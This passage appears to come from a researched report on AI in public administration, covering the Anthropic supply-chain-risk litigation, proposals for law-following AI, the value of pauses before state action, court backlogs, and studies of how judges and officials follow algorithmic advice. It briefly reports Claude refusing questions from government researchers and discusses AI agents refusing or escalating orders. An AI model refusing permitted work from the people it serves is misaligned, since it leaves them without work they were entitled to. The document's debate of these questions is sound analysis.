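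Anthropic held to its position, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that agencies across the government began to comply almost at once. Six months later Judge Rita Lin set aside the actions they had taken to carry out the president's order. I find it hard to blame the officials much for complying, since no court had ruled when the order came, and judges have disagreed about the dispute ever since.

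Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company had not received the hearing it was due, and that it was not a supply chain risk under the statute before her, whose definition requires an adversary. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. In the court's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish it for its opinions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's objection that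 a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

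The litigation is unfinished, but for now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

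Anthropic was a weak check even before the ban. The District Court found that its restrictions on the department were purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Anthropic could object or stop selling. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department had many to choose from, much as the minister can look for a more willing analyst.

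A supplier also has less claim to act as a check than an official does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This is the same democratic objection raised against unelected staff, but it is stronger here because the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. The company's two limits also went further than a refusal to break the law, because they would have applied even if Congress had expressly authorised the uses. Anthropic could reply that any seller may decline a sale, and Lin agreed that the government may not punish a company for its criticism. That protects the company's freedom, but the public still has to rely on individual suppliers having scruples.

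### AI trained to follow the law

*Law-following AI*, a 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and others, would require AI agents themselves to refuse illegal actions, even when these would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the reasoning, which comes from the law on people who act for others. An employee has to obey the law whatever her employer wants, which keeps employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm. If an AI agent took over her job without that duty, employers could profit this way again.

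In the benefits office, such an agent would refuse to match the opposition list if the law prohibited political targeting. It would have no pension to lose, and repeated requests would not change its answer. Modern AI models already refuse some requests, as the agency researchers who used Claude found, but it is harder to get them to refuse the right ones.

Its designers would first have to choose which laws it must follow. An agent that strictly obeyed every regulation might refuse to restore a family's payments because a form arrived a day late. Forethought leaves the choice open, but mentions a minimal version in which government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. That rule would cover a coup but probably not the list of opposition families.

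Some laws also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, points out that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Other actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a clerk does little damage by reading one claimant's public posts, but an AI agent that read every citizen's posts would be a surveillance system, and it might not break any law. Anthropic had a similar worry about the phrase "all lawful uses".

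Someone also has to decide cases where it is unclear whether an order is lawful. In the dispute over Claude, for example, Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached opposite conclusions on whether the government had violated the company's freedom of speech. An AI agent that received the order to remove Claude on 27 February would have had to guess whether the order was lawful. If it deferred to the government's lawyers, a leader who controlled the lawyers would control the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem about the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, and ask whether the office needs reform to prevent biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders could use AI to write justifications that other AI systems would accept.

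If the agent relied on its own reading of the law instead, its developers would gain a good deal of power over the government. Another complication, according to Kolt (2026) in *Superintelligence and Law*, is that AI agents will increasingly write and interpret law themselves, including the rules that govern them. Under a more modest design, the agent would refuse in clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a court or an official outside the minister's control. This seems the most workable design, but it still needs a human who can refuse an unlawful order.

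Twenty officials handling an order make somewhat separate judgments, while 20 copies of one model will tend to make the same judgment. A model that recognised and stopped 99% of unlawful orders would be a great improvement on the staff who worked on robodebt. But a clever memo that got past one copy would probably get past the others too, and no clerk would be left to notice the problem. Using models from several developers would help to the extent that the models differ.

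People can also object to an order that is cruel but legal, while an agent trained only to follow the law would carry it out. A refusal stays secret unless somebody reports it, and an agent that only refuses would leave the minister free to try again with different wording. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could alert Congress automatically in some cases.

He could also replace it with an agent that does not refuse. Suppliers might not be able to keep such refusals in their models either. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court held that training restrictions into a model can count as "manipulating" it, whatever the supplier's motive. The same reasoning might apply to a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, although the department would still have to justify treating those refusals as a security risk. A statute requiring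 government AI to follow the law would be a firmer basis for such refusals than a supplier's terms.

Law-following AI is therefore a useful supplement to officials who could object, but a poor reason to remove the last of them. An agency that automated most of the travel match could still keep a few officials who can read the agent's instructions and are legally protected if they report them. They would not have to review every file, because an official who saw that the instructions named only opposition families would know enough to refuse.

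## Why institutions need time before they act

An official who sees that an AI agent has been told to suspend payments only to opposition families can refuse to cooperate, but her refusal helps most before the payments stop. She has to find someone to tell, a lawyer has to look up the statute, and a judge may have to hear both sides. That takes days at best, while a benefits system can suspend 10,000 payments in an afternoon.

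A pause is time that an institution sets aside before adopting a system or carrying out a decision, so that people can check it and object. It is one kind of friction, which is anything, intended or not, that slows a decision or requires more people to agree to it.

Suppose the benefits office writes to tell the mother whose travel records look suspicious that her child benefit will stop in two weeks. In that time, she can send a payslip or show that she never boarded the plane. A clerk who has opened six such replies in a morning can tell her manager that something is wrong with the data. If the office must give reasons in its letters, somebody has to write down that the only evidence is a flight booking, and may notice that this evidence is weak. If the mother goes to court, the judge can rule while the payments are still arriving. If the office had stopped them first, she could make the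 same arguments, but she would be short of money in the meantime.

Waiting before acting doesn't help people who don't know they have been asked to respond. Michigan's MIDAS system sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, so a longer wait for answers would have helped few of them.

### Before adoption and before effect

A pause before an agency adopts a system gives people time to ask whether it is lawful, whether the data mean what everyone assumes, and who will deal with problems when it goes wrong. Robodebt needed such a pause, but an extra month would not have helped unless someone had also been required to show ministers the advice that income averaging was unlawful.

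HMRC took some time before its full rollout, but its 2024 pilot put the payroll check first and so tested a different scheme from the one it later ran. Agencies need to pause again before making large changes to a system, because otherwise they can get a careful version approved and then run a careless one.

A pause before a decision takes effect gives an institution time to catch mistakes that nobody could have foreseen when it adopted the system, such as one caused by a family's cancelled holiday. The families HMRC investigated had no such pause, because HMRC suspended their payments at the start of each enquiry. But a pause is a poor remedy for a bad method like robodebt's, because a clerk who corrected one debt could not change how the others were calculated.

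A delay can help expose some kinds of misuse. Even if no single file on the minister's list looks wrong, ten organisers who get the same letter in the same week may well compare notes. With two weeks' notice, they can take the pattern to a journalist or a court before anyone loses a payment.

### Whether AI wears institutions down

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025; published in the UC Law Journal in 2026) makes a much larger claim about what is lost when institutions speed up, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, use "institutions" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, not the particular courts and hospitals that follow them. They argue that people trust an institution because its members follow known rules, answer to someone for breaking them, and revise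 them slowly by arguing about them.

Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages institutions in three ways. It erodes expertise, because staff who hand tasks to a machine lose the skill to do them. An office that replaces an experienced officer with software also loses what she would have taught her successor. AI short-circuits decisions by hiding moral choices inside a tool. When an insurer's AI filters medical bills, for example, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up, and nobody asks whether the rule is fair. AI also isolates people, who deal with an agreeable machine instead of colleagues who see things differently.

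Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed that public bodies use AI only with clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that it works. Hartzog and Silbey reject this remedy, replying that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly weaken such protections.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered them in January 2026. He mainly objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. In his view, they describe how courts and universities ought to work, though real ones often work badly. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's example of legal help. An imperfect chatbot compares poorly with a competent lawyer, but many people would otherwise get no help. Perlman wants institutions to sort good uses of AI from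 bad ones.

The argument about short-circuited decisions holds up best because it applies even when the AI is accurate. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting a warning that American missiles were on their way. The warning was a system error, and a direct link from the sensors to the high command would have passed it on. Hartzog and Silbey go too far when they add that AI has no impetus to challenge its superiors, since models do refuse some requests. But an official's superiors can be obliged to answer her objection, and no one yet has that obligation when an AI objects.

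Their claim about expertise is plausible, though the evidence is still early. Much of it consists of office workers' reports that they thought less hard when they used AI. Their other claim, that AI systems rarely produce original ideas, is out of date, but the rest of their case doesn't depend on it.

For courts and agencies, the claim about isolation looks like the weakest of the three, though Horwitz calls it probably the most indisputable. In one study Horwitz cites, 54% of people who received "workslop", AI output that makes extra work for others, saw the colleague who sent it as less creative, and 42% saw that colleague as less trustworthy. Sloppy work done by hand would probably have a similar effect.

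The claim that the damage is inevitable fails. Robodebt and HMRC's travel match hid their rules and bypassed experienced staff without AI in the current sense. Hartzog and Silbey's chief example is the cost-cutting group DOGE, whose leaders wanted to remove officials and used AI to help. Horwitz argues that commitment to institutions was declining well before AI, and compares AI to an accelerant on a house already on fire.

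In another of their examples, a taxpayer learns that she owes $100,000 because an AI system found the debt, and the government cannot explain how. If the law required written reasons, the tax office could not lawfully send that demand. They would answer that the office will get around the requirement, and HMRC's treatment of its payroll check supports that objection. But that is a reason to make safeguards hard to remove.

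Horwitz describes the dispute as one between precaution and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A pause before adoption makes sense on either view. Someone who fears irreversible damage wants time to prevent it, and Perlman's sorting of good uses from bad has to happen before an agency buys the tool and lets its staff go.

### Which friction is worth keeping

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks friction is part of what makes a government liberal. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he writes that officials argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and stall decisions they oppose, and that this protects the public from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. He uses the word "algocracy" only for algorithms that support human institutions of this kind. He calls the result "algoarchy" when that resistance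 is gone, and he does not think many isolated workers clicking "approve" would prevent it.

Livermore's test case is Albania, whose government announced that, to end corruption, an AI avatar would select the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He considers this defensible but sees a drawback. An official who steers a contract to a relative is corrupt, but contracts that go to an emerging community may help it enter politics and rival the governing coalition. An algorithm might not distinguish the two. A losing bidder might not be able to either, which makes the example awkward for him.

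Slow-walking has the same defect, since nobody else can test the official's reasons. A planned pause offers much of the protection Livermore wants, but in the open. Everyone knows when it starts and ends, people outside the agency can use it too, and the minister gets a chance to answer.

Other friction is simply a nuisance. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to the interview, Gao distinguishes barriers that shut citizens out from limits that restrain the state. Language can shut citizens out, and the European Union, which has 24 official languages, uses machine translation to lower that barrier. The cost and labour of watching people used to limit state surveillance, and AI removes that limit too.

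This suggests making it easier for people to reach the state and harder for the state to act against them. The benefits office could use a machine to translate its letters and sort the replies, but still wait two weeks before stopping a payment. The rule is less helpful when one citizen needs the state to act against another. A victim waiting for a trial wants the state to move faster, while the defendant may want it to take care.

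### Slowing the purchase

Sanchez-Graells, in *Creating (positive) friction in AI procurement*, wants public bodies to take longer before they buy AI. He would prefer an independent authority to license each system, but he sees no political will for that. He proposes instead a structured process inside the institution, with impact assessments, collective deliberation and several points at which someone can stop the project.

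Some of the questions from a session he led at a 2024 procurement summit are simple. Could the agency get the same result without AI, or with a simpler kind? Would the money be available if the project did not involve AI? Will one team with several kinds of expertise work on this and nothing else? Another is whether automation will remove a bottleneck or just move it. HMRC would have benefited from considering that question. Matching travel data let it open enquiries quickly, but shifted the slow work of establishing where a family had been onto the families themselves, and then onto the staff who took their calls.

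These ideas come from a discussion among practitioners and have not been tested. An agency that has already made up its mind can fill in an impact assessment in an afternoon. The power to stop the project matters more than the number of questions in the assessment, and it is most useful when held by someone who does not depend on the project going ahead.

### What a two-week hold is worth

Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, treat friction as a tool with drawbacks rather than an end in itself. They write mainly about websites and social media, but they use the speed bump as their model. Research in many countries has found that speed bumps slow drivers and reduce injuries to pedestrians. Speed bumps may also slow ambulances, and they stay in the road after they are no longer needed.

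Frischmann and Benesch propose examining six things in any such measure: the kind of drag it creates, its effect on people, how the design produces that effect, its purpose, when it applies, and who decides. An agency that puts a hold on benefit decisions should give an official the power to shorten or drop it. Frischmann and Benesch also quote a Pennsylvania handbook that recommends considering measures against speeding only on roads where at least about one in seven drivers exceeds the limit by more than ten miles an hour. An agency could likewise measure its errors before choosing to delay its decisions.

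Suppose a benefits office is about to send 10,000 notices stopping a payment. Holding each notice for two weeks would cost £8, including postage, staff time and money paid to people who turn out not to be entitled to it. A wrongful stop would cost a family £600 in late rent, borrowing and hours on the phone. The hold would catch half the errors.

If *e* is the share of notices that are wrong, the hold prevents an average loss of 0.5 × £600 × *e* per case. The hold costs £8 per case, so it saves more than it costs only if *e* exceeds 8 / (0.5 × 600), or about 2.7%. At an error rate of 1%, the office spends £80,000 to spare 50 families a total loss of £30,000. At 5%, the same £80,000 spares 250 families a total loss of £150,000.

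The share of errors the hold catches matters as much as the error rate. If the letter is so confusing that the hold catches only a tenth of the mistakes, the break-even error rate rises to about 13%. Even then, a hold would have been worthwhile for HMRC's travel match, since well over half of its enquiries led to a family wrongly losing its payments.

But the calculation assumes that each mistake is separate, like one family's cancelled flight. Suppose the whole scheme is unlawful, as robodebt was. All 10,000 notices are then wrong and will cost families £6 million. Checking them individually may catch very few, because the clerks are applying the unlawful rule correctly. But one family that wins in court during the hold can save all 10,000. On these figures, if there is more than a 1.3% chance that the scheme is unlawful and somebody proves it in time, the hold is worth its £80,000 even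 if it never catches an individual mistake.

The difficulty is proving it in time. Most lawsuits take longer than two weeks, so a judge would have to order a temporary stop that covered everybody. The office might also withdraw the notice to the family that sued and carry on with the other 9,999. Sending the notices in batches of 500 would be safer, because a challenge to the first batch could protect the 9,500 families who had not yet received a letter, even if the challenge took longer than two weeks.

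### When waiting denies justice

Courts already have long delays, and much of that delay helps nobody. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 outstanding cases at the end of June 2026, almost double the number in 2020, according to Lithgow's *Controversial plan to curb jury trials scrapped*. The Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026) shows that it completed 27,837 cases from April to June. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly nine months even if no new cases arrived. The magistrates' courts, which handle lesser offences, had 380,230 open cases, 70% more than at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026).

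In early October 2026, the Crown Court had nearly 10,000 trials that would not start before 2028, including 555 listed for 2030, according to Press Association figures in HeadTopics' *England Wales Court Backlog Hits Record High With Trials Delayed Past 2030*. More than 1,000 of the cases involve rape allegations. The Victims' Commissioner said some victims wait nine years from reporting a crime to the trial, and many lose confidence and withdraw.

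India's backlog is far larger, at more than 58 million cases in November 2026, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam. It is also growing. ETV Bharat's *मुकदमेबाजी से आम आदमी ही नहीं, सरकार भी त्रस्त* (2026), a Hindi report from October, gives 4.13 million cases filed in the previous month and 3.40 million disposed of. Thyagarajan, in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, reported that the district courts had 81,275 cases more than 30 years old in July. The law minister has said that witnesses in some cases have died while the cases were still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre plans evening courts in three states to clear case backlog*.

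A backlog differs from a pause because nobody uses the time. The mother uses a two-week hold to find her payslip, and a clerk reads it, whereas a file that waits 30 years sits on a shelf while the evidence gets worse. The waiting doesn't make the parties better prepared either. Madhyamam reports that government lawyers in India, who represent the courts' largest litigant, add to the delays by arriving unprepared and repeatedly asking for postponements.

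However, a pause turns into a backlog when nobody has time to deal with the objections. If 2,000 of the 10,000 families in the invented example write back and each letter takes half an hour to handle, the office needs 1,000 hours of staff time. If it doesn't have those hours, it must either stop the payments without reading the letters or prolong the hold.

Long delays also put other safeguards at risk. Sir Keir Starmer's government proposed letting judges try many Crown Court cases without a jury to reduce the backlog. His successor, Andy Burnham, dropped most of the plan in October 2026, keeping judge-only trials for some fraud and financial offences. The Criminal Bar Association (2026) had argued that the government should instead let the courts sit to their full capacity. If the plan had gone through, many defendants would have lost a jury trial because the courts were slow. Hartzog and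 Silbey concede that slow and expensive institutions lose the public's trust.

Perlman's question about the baseline matters here. AI that translates evidence or sorts filings could shorten the queue without cutting the time a judge spends thinking, and India's government plans to use AI, along with evening sittings, to reduce its court backlog. But faster tools do not guarantee shorter queues. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, notes that people never pursue most of their legal claims, and that AI sharply cuts the cost of producing legal documents. Arbel worries that improving access to justice may make its delivery worse. If filing a claim becomes easy and the number of judges stays the same, everyone waits longer.

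An essay on the site AI as Normal Technology also argues that AI is unlikely to make legal outcomes cheaper by default, partly because the value of legal work is often relative. A tenant with a better brief gains little if the landlord's brief has improved as much.

### How long to wait

If an office waits two weeks before stopping a family's payments, the family still has money during the wait, but the same delay before starting payments leaves the family without it. An office should therefore generally pause before decisions that take something away, and pay promptly when it decides in someone's favour. The exception is large payments to strangers who may disappear with the money, which should also wait.

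The invented example also shows when a pause should end. Suppose 5% of the notices are wrong and each week of the hold costs £4 per notice. The first week catches 35% of the errors, the second another 15%, and a third would catch only 3% more. Per notice, the first week prevents a loss of 0.05 × 0.35 × £600, or £10.50, and the second prevents a loss of £4.50. The third would prevent a loss of 90p, less than the £4 it would cost, so the office should stop after two. If the notices were evictions and each mistake cost a family £20,000, the third week would prevent a loss of £30 per notice, and the office should wait longer even if each week cost several times as much.

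An institution can act sooner when its mistakes are easy to reverse. An office that restores wrongly stopped payments within days and covers the bank charges can use a shorter waiting period. But money can't make up for wrongly deporting a person to a country where the police are looking for him, so he should be able to stay until a court has had a real chance to rule.

Sometimes waiting is dangerous too. A social worker who believes a child is in danger can't give two weeks' notice, and a bank that warns a fraudster before freezing an account gives the fraudster time to empty it. Both have to act first, but the emergency order or the freeze can lapse after a few days unless someone independent renews it. Petrov had only minutes to judge whether a missile warning was real. With so little time to check, it matters most to choose the course that people can still correct if it turns out to be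 wrong.

Delaying adoption also harms people if the new system is better than the old one. If an AI gets 30 fewer files wrong in every 1,000 than officials do, a delay of 10,000 files leads to 300 more bad decisions. A small trial reduces that harm, provided the agency keeps the staff and records it would need to return to the old system. The agency can switch off a tool that performs poorly in a day, but it may need years to hire and train officers who can read a payroll record, so it should wait longest before laying off those officers.

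## How well people catch bad AI recommendations

An officer who can read a payroll record is a safeguard only if she notices the AI's mistakes and leaves its correct recommendations alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit files, only 20 of the official's 55 overrides were right. When there are just two possible decisions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Reaching that share gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find among more correct recommendations.

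How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor measure of her skill at catching its mistakes. Researchers need to know what she does when the AI is wrong, but for many real decisions nobody can be sure whether it was. Studies handle this problem differently, which is one reason their results seem to disagree.

### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The job and loan applicants were 528 members of the public. They had spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for doing a job, and had played a game in which they received money and chose how much to send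 back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

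The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as often as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI favoured neither gender, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard advice that would help, although their behavior looks like the opposite fault, automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. The AI's weak influence was still enough to reverse the group's gender bias, but it was too slight for anyone to detect in one person's 12 choices.

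In the experiment, the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (about 92% accuracy against 85% for lending), so professionals who followed it may have noticed the discrimination but preferred the money. In interviews afterwards, thirteen participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned which of their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

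*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect among 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

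In one hiring study, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When a simulated AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for a high-status job, about 90% of choices favoured the group it recommended. With milder biases modelled on those of real language models, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices substantially towards them.

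These participants were not professional recruiters, and the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable, and even a careful reader could not have caught a mistake in any single recommendation. As with the minister's list of opposition families, people can see the discrimination only by looking at all the choices together.

### Experts who know more than the score

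Admissions officers at a selective American university were much harder to sway. The university gave them a score from 1 to 10 predicting each applicant's chance of admission. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models of similar accuracy and, for each of 19,545 applications, chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so if officers simply followed the score, an applicant's chances would depend on which model was chosen.

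When officers saw the higher of the two scores, an applicant's chance of admission rose by only an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error still allows an effect of about one point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the score could have had a small influence on borderline cases. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university meant the score mainly to show which applications deserved early attention.

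The experiment cannot show whether officers caught bad scores, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. An officer who ignored every score, good or bad, would produce the same result. Studies of child-welfare hotlines provide more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues cite a study of call screeners who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The screeners followed the score less often when the one displayed was incorrect, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that screeners' judgment reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

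Other cited evidence is less encouraging. In one experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The screeners may have done better because they had information that the score lacked, or because they were experienced and doing their normal jobs. These studies cannot separate the two explanations.

### Judges who overrule a risk assessment

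Judges setting bail in the United States have minutes to decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. Many see a risk assessment that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. A judge's mistake is public when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well.

To learn whether a judge's overrides help, researchers must estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to do this in a large mid-Atlantic city, where cases reach judges more or less at random. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release more of them than others.

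Suppose a judge releases 75% of her defendants. She should be compared with an algorithm that also releases 75%, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. Judges detained some of these low-scoring people, so we don't know how many of them would have missed court or been rearrested if released. But suppose one judge released 80% of the low-scoring group, and 14% of those released missed court or were rearrested, while a more lenient judge released 90%, and 15% did. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. If the figure was 18% among the defendants released by the judge who released 75%, she did worse than the algorithm would have. Leniency cannot explain the difference, because she and the algorithm released the same share of defendants.

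Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for each judge, using real scores and a range of cut-offs. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 version in the Review of Economic Studies, and add that the better judges' overrides were fairer as well as more accurate.

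The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the worse judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had about as much experience on the bench.

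The study covers 62 judges in one city, so the 10% is only about six people. The estimates also depend on extending the line correctly beyond the most lenient judge, although other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Finally, the study counts it as a mistake when a judge releases a risky defendant out of mercy. That is fair here because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but it would not be fair for sentencing, where judges may consider much else.

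### Following advice to avoid blame

An official may follow a recommendation because she believes it or because it protects her if things go wrong. A change in Kentucky gave researchers a rare chance to separate these reasons. In June 2011, the state legislature added a recommendation to the risk assessment judges already had, without changing how the risk was calculated.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reproduces the scoring table, which had 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant got seven points for having another case pending, for example, and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Up to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 or more was high, and judges saw only the category. Just before the new law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases.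 The law recommended no money bail for both groups, so a single point, from 13 to 14, was enough to lose a defendant the recommendation of leniency.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 50% after a law introduced algorithmic recommendations. Part of the rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had been ignoring. To account for this, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the category changed but the recommendation did not. Judges had already been using the category in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the moderate-high boundary to the recommendation itself.

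The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it influenced them because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. However, the study did not observe judges' motives, and some may have thought that elected legislators were entitled to set the policy. It also measured how much judges changed their decisions, but did not establish whether the new decisions were better.

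If Albright is right, teaching officials to spot errors will not be enough. A clerk in the benefits office who recognizes a weak recommendation may still approve it, because she would have to explain herself if she overrode it and was wrong. But fear of blame does not fully explain when officials override recommendations. Other work by Albright on the same reform, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

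### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA scores defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The trial covered 1,891 cases, with judges randomly assigned to see or not see the recommendation in each case.

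Randomisation is another way around the problem of unseen outcomes. If 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to each half of the trial, about the same number in each half would behave well if released. The researchers don't need to know that number to compare the halves. If judges with the tool release 600 people who behave well, and judges without it release 580, judges with the tool must have demanded cash unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people. The researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who offends.

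Seeing the PSA's recommendations had some influence on judges but did not change their overall error rate. Judges agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases when they could not see it and 75% when they could. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. A language model deciding alone would also have done worse. No algorithm decided any cases, so the researchers calculated a range within which each one's error rate must lie.

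The same research group ran another trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial using 9,855 cases. Utah judges make the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record they look up, and sometimes the PSA.

Judges in Utah were far harsher than the tool, unlike those in Wisconsin, who had been more lenient than it. When the PSA recommended release, Utah judges demanded cash bail in about 80% of cases if they could not see the recommendation and about 72% if they could, so they mostly did not defer to it.

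Whether that change was an improvement depends on how many unnecessary bail orders one would accept to prevent one crime, which is a value judgment that a trial can't settle. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk assessment predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would make any difference. Some people will be rearrested only if they are released, some whatever the judge does, and some only if the judge demands cash, for instance because bail has made their situation worse. The researchers therefore tested many ways of weighing crime against unnecessary bail. The more harm they assumed cash bail does, the more often judges made better decisions with the PSA than without it. Under other assumptions, the result was unclear or the judges did better without it.

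### Why the results seem to conflict

The algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the judges in Wisconsin. The two studies involved different judges and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the PSA's own recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges working without the PSA required it in about 25%.

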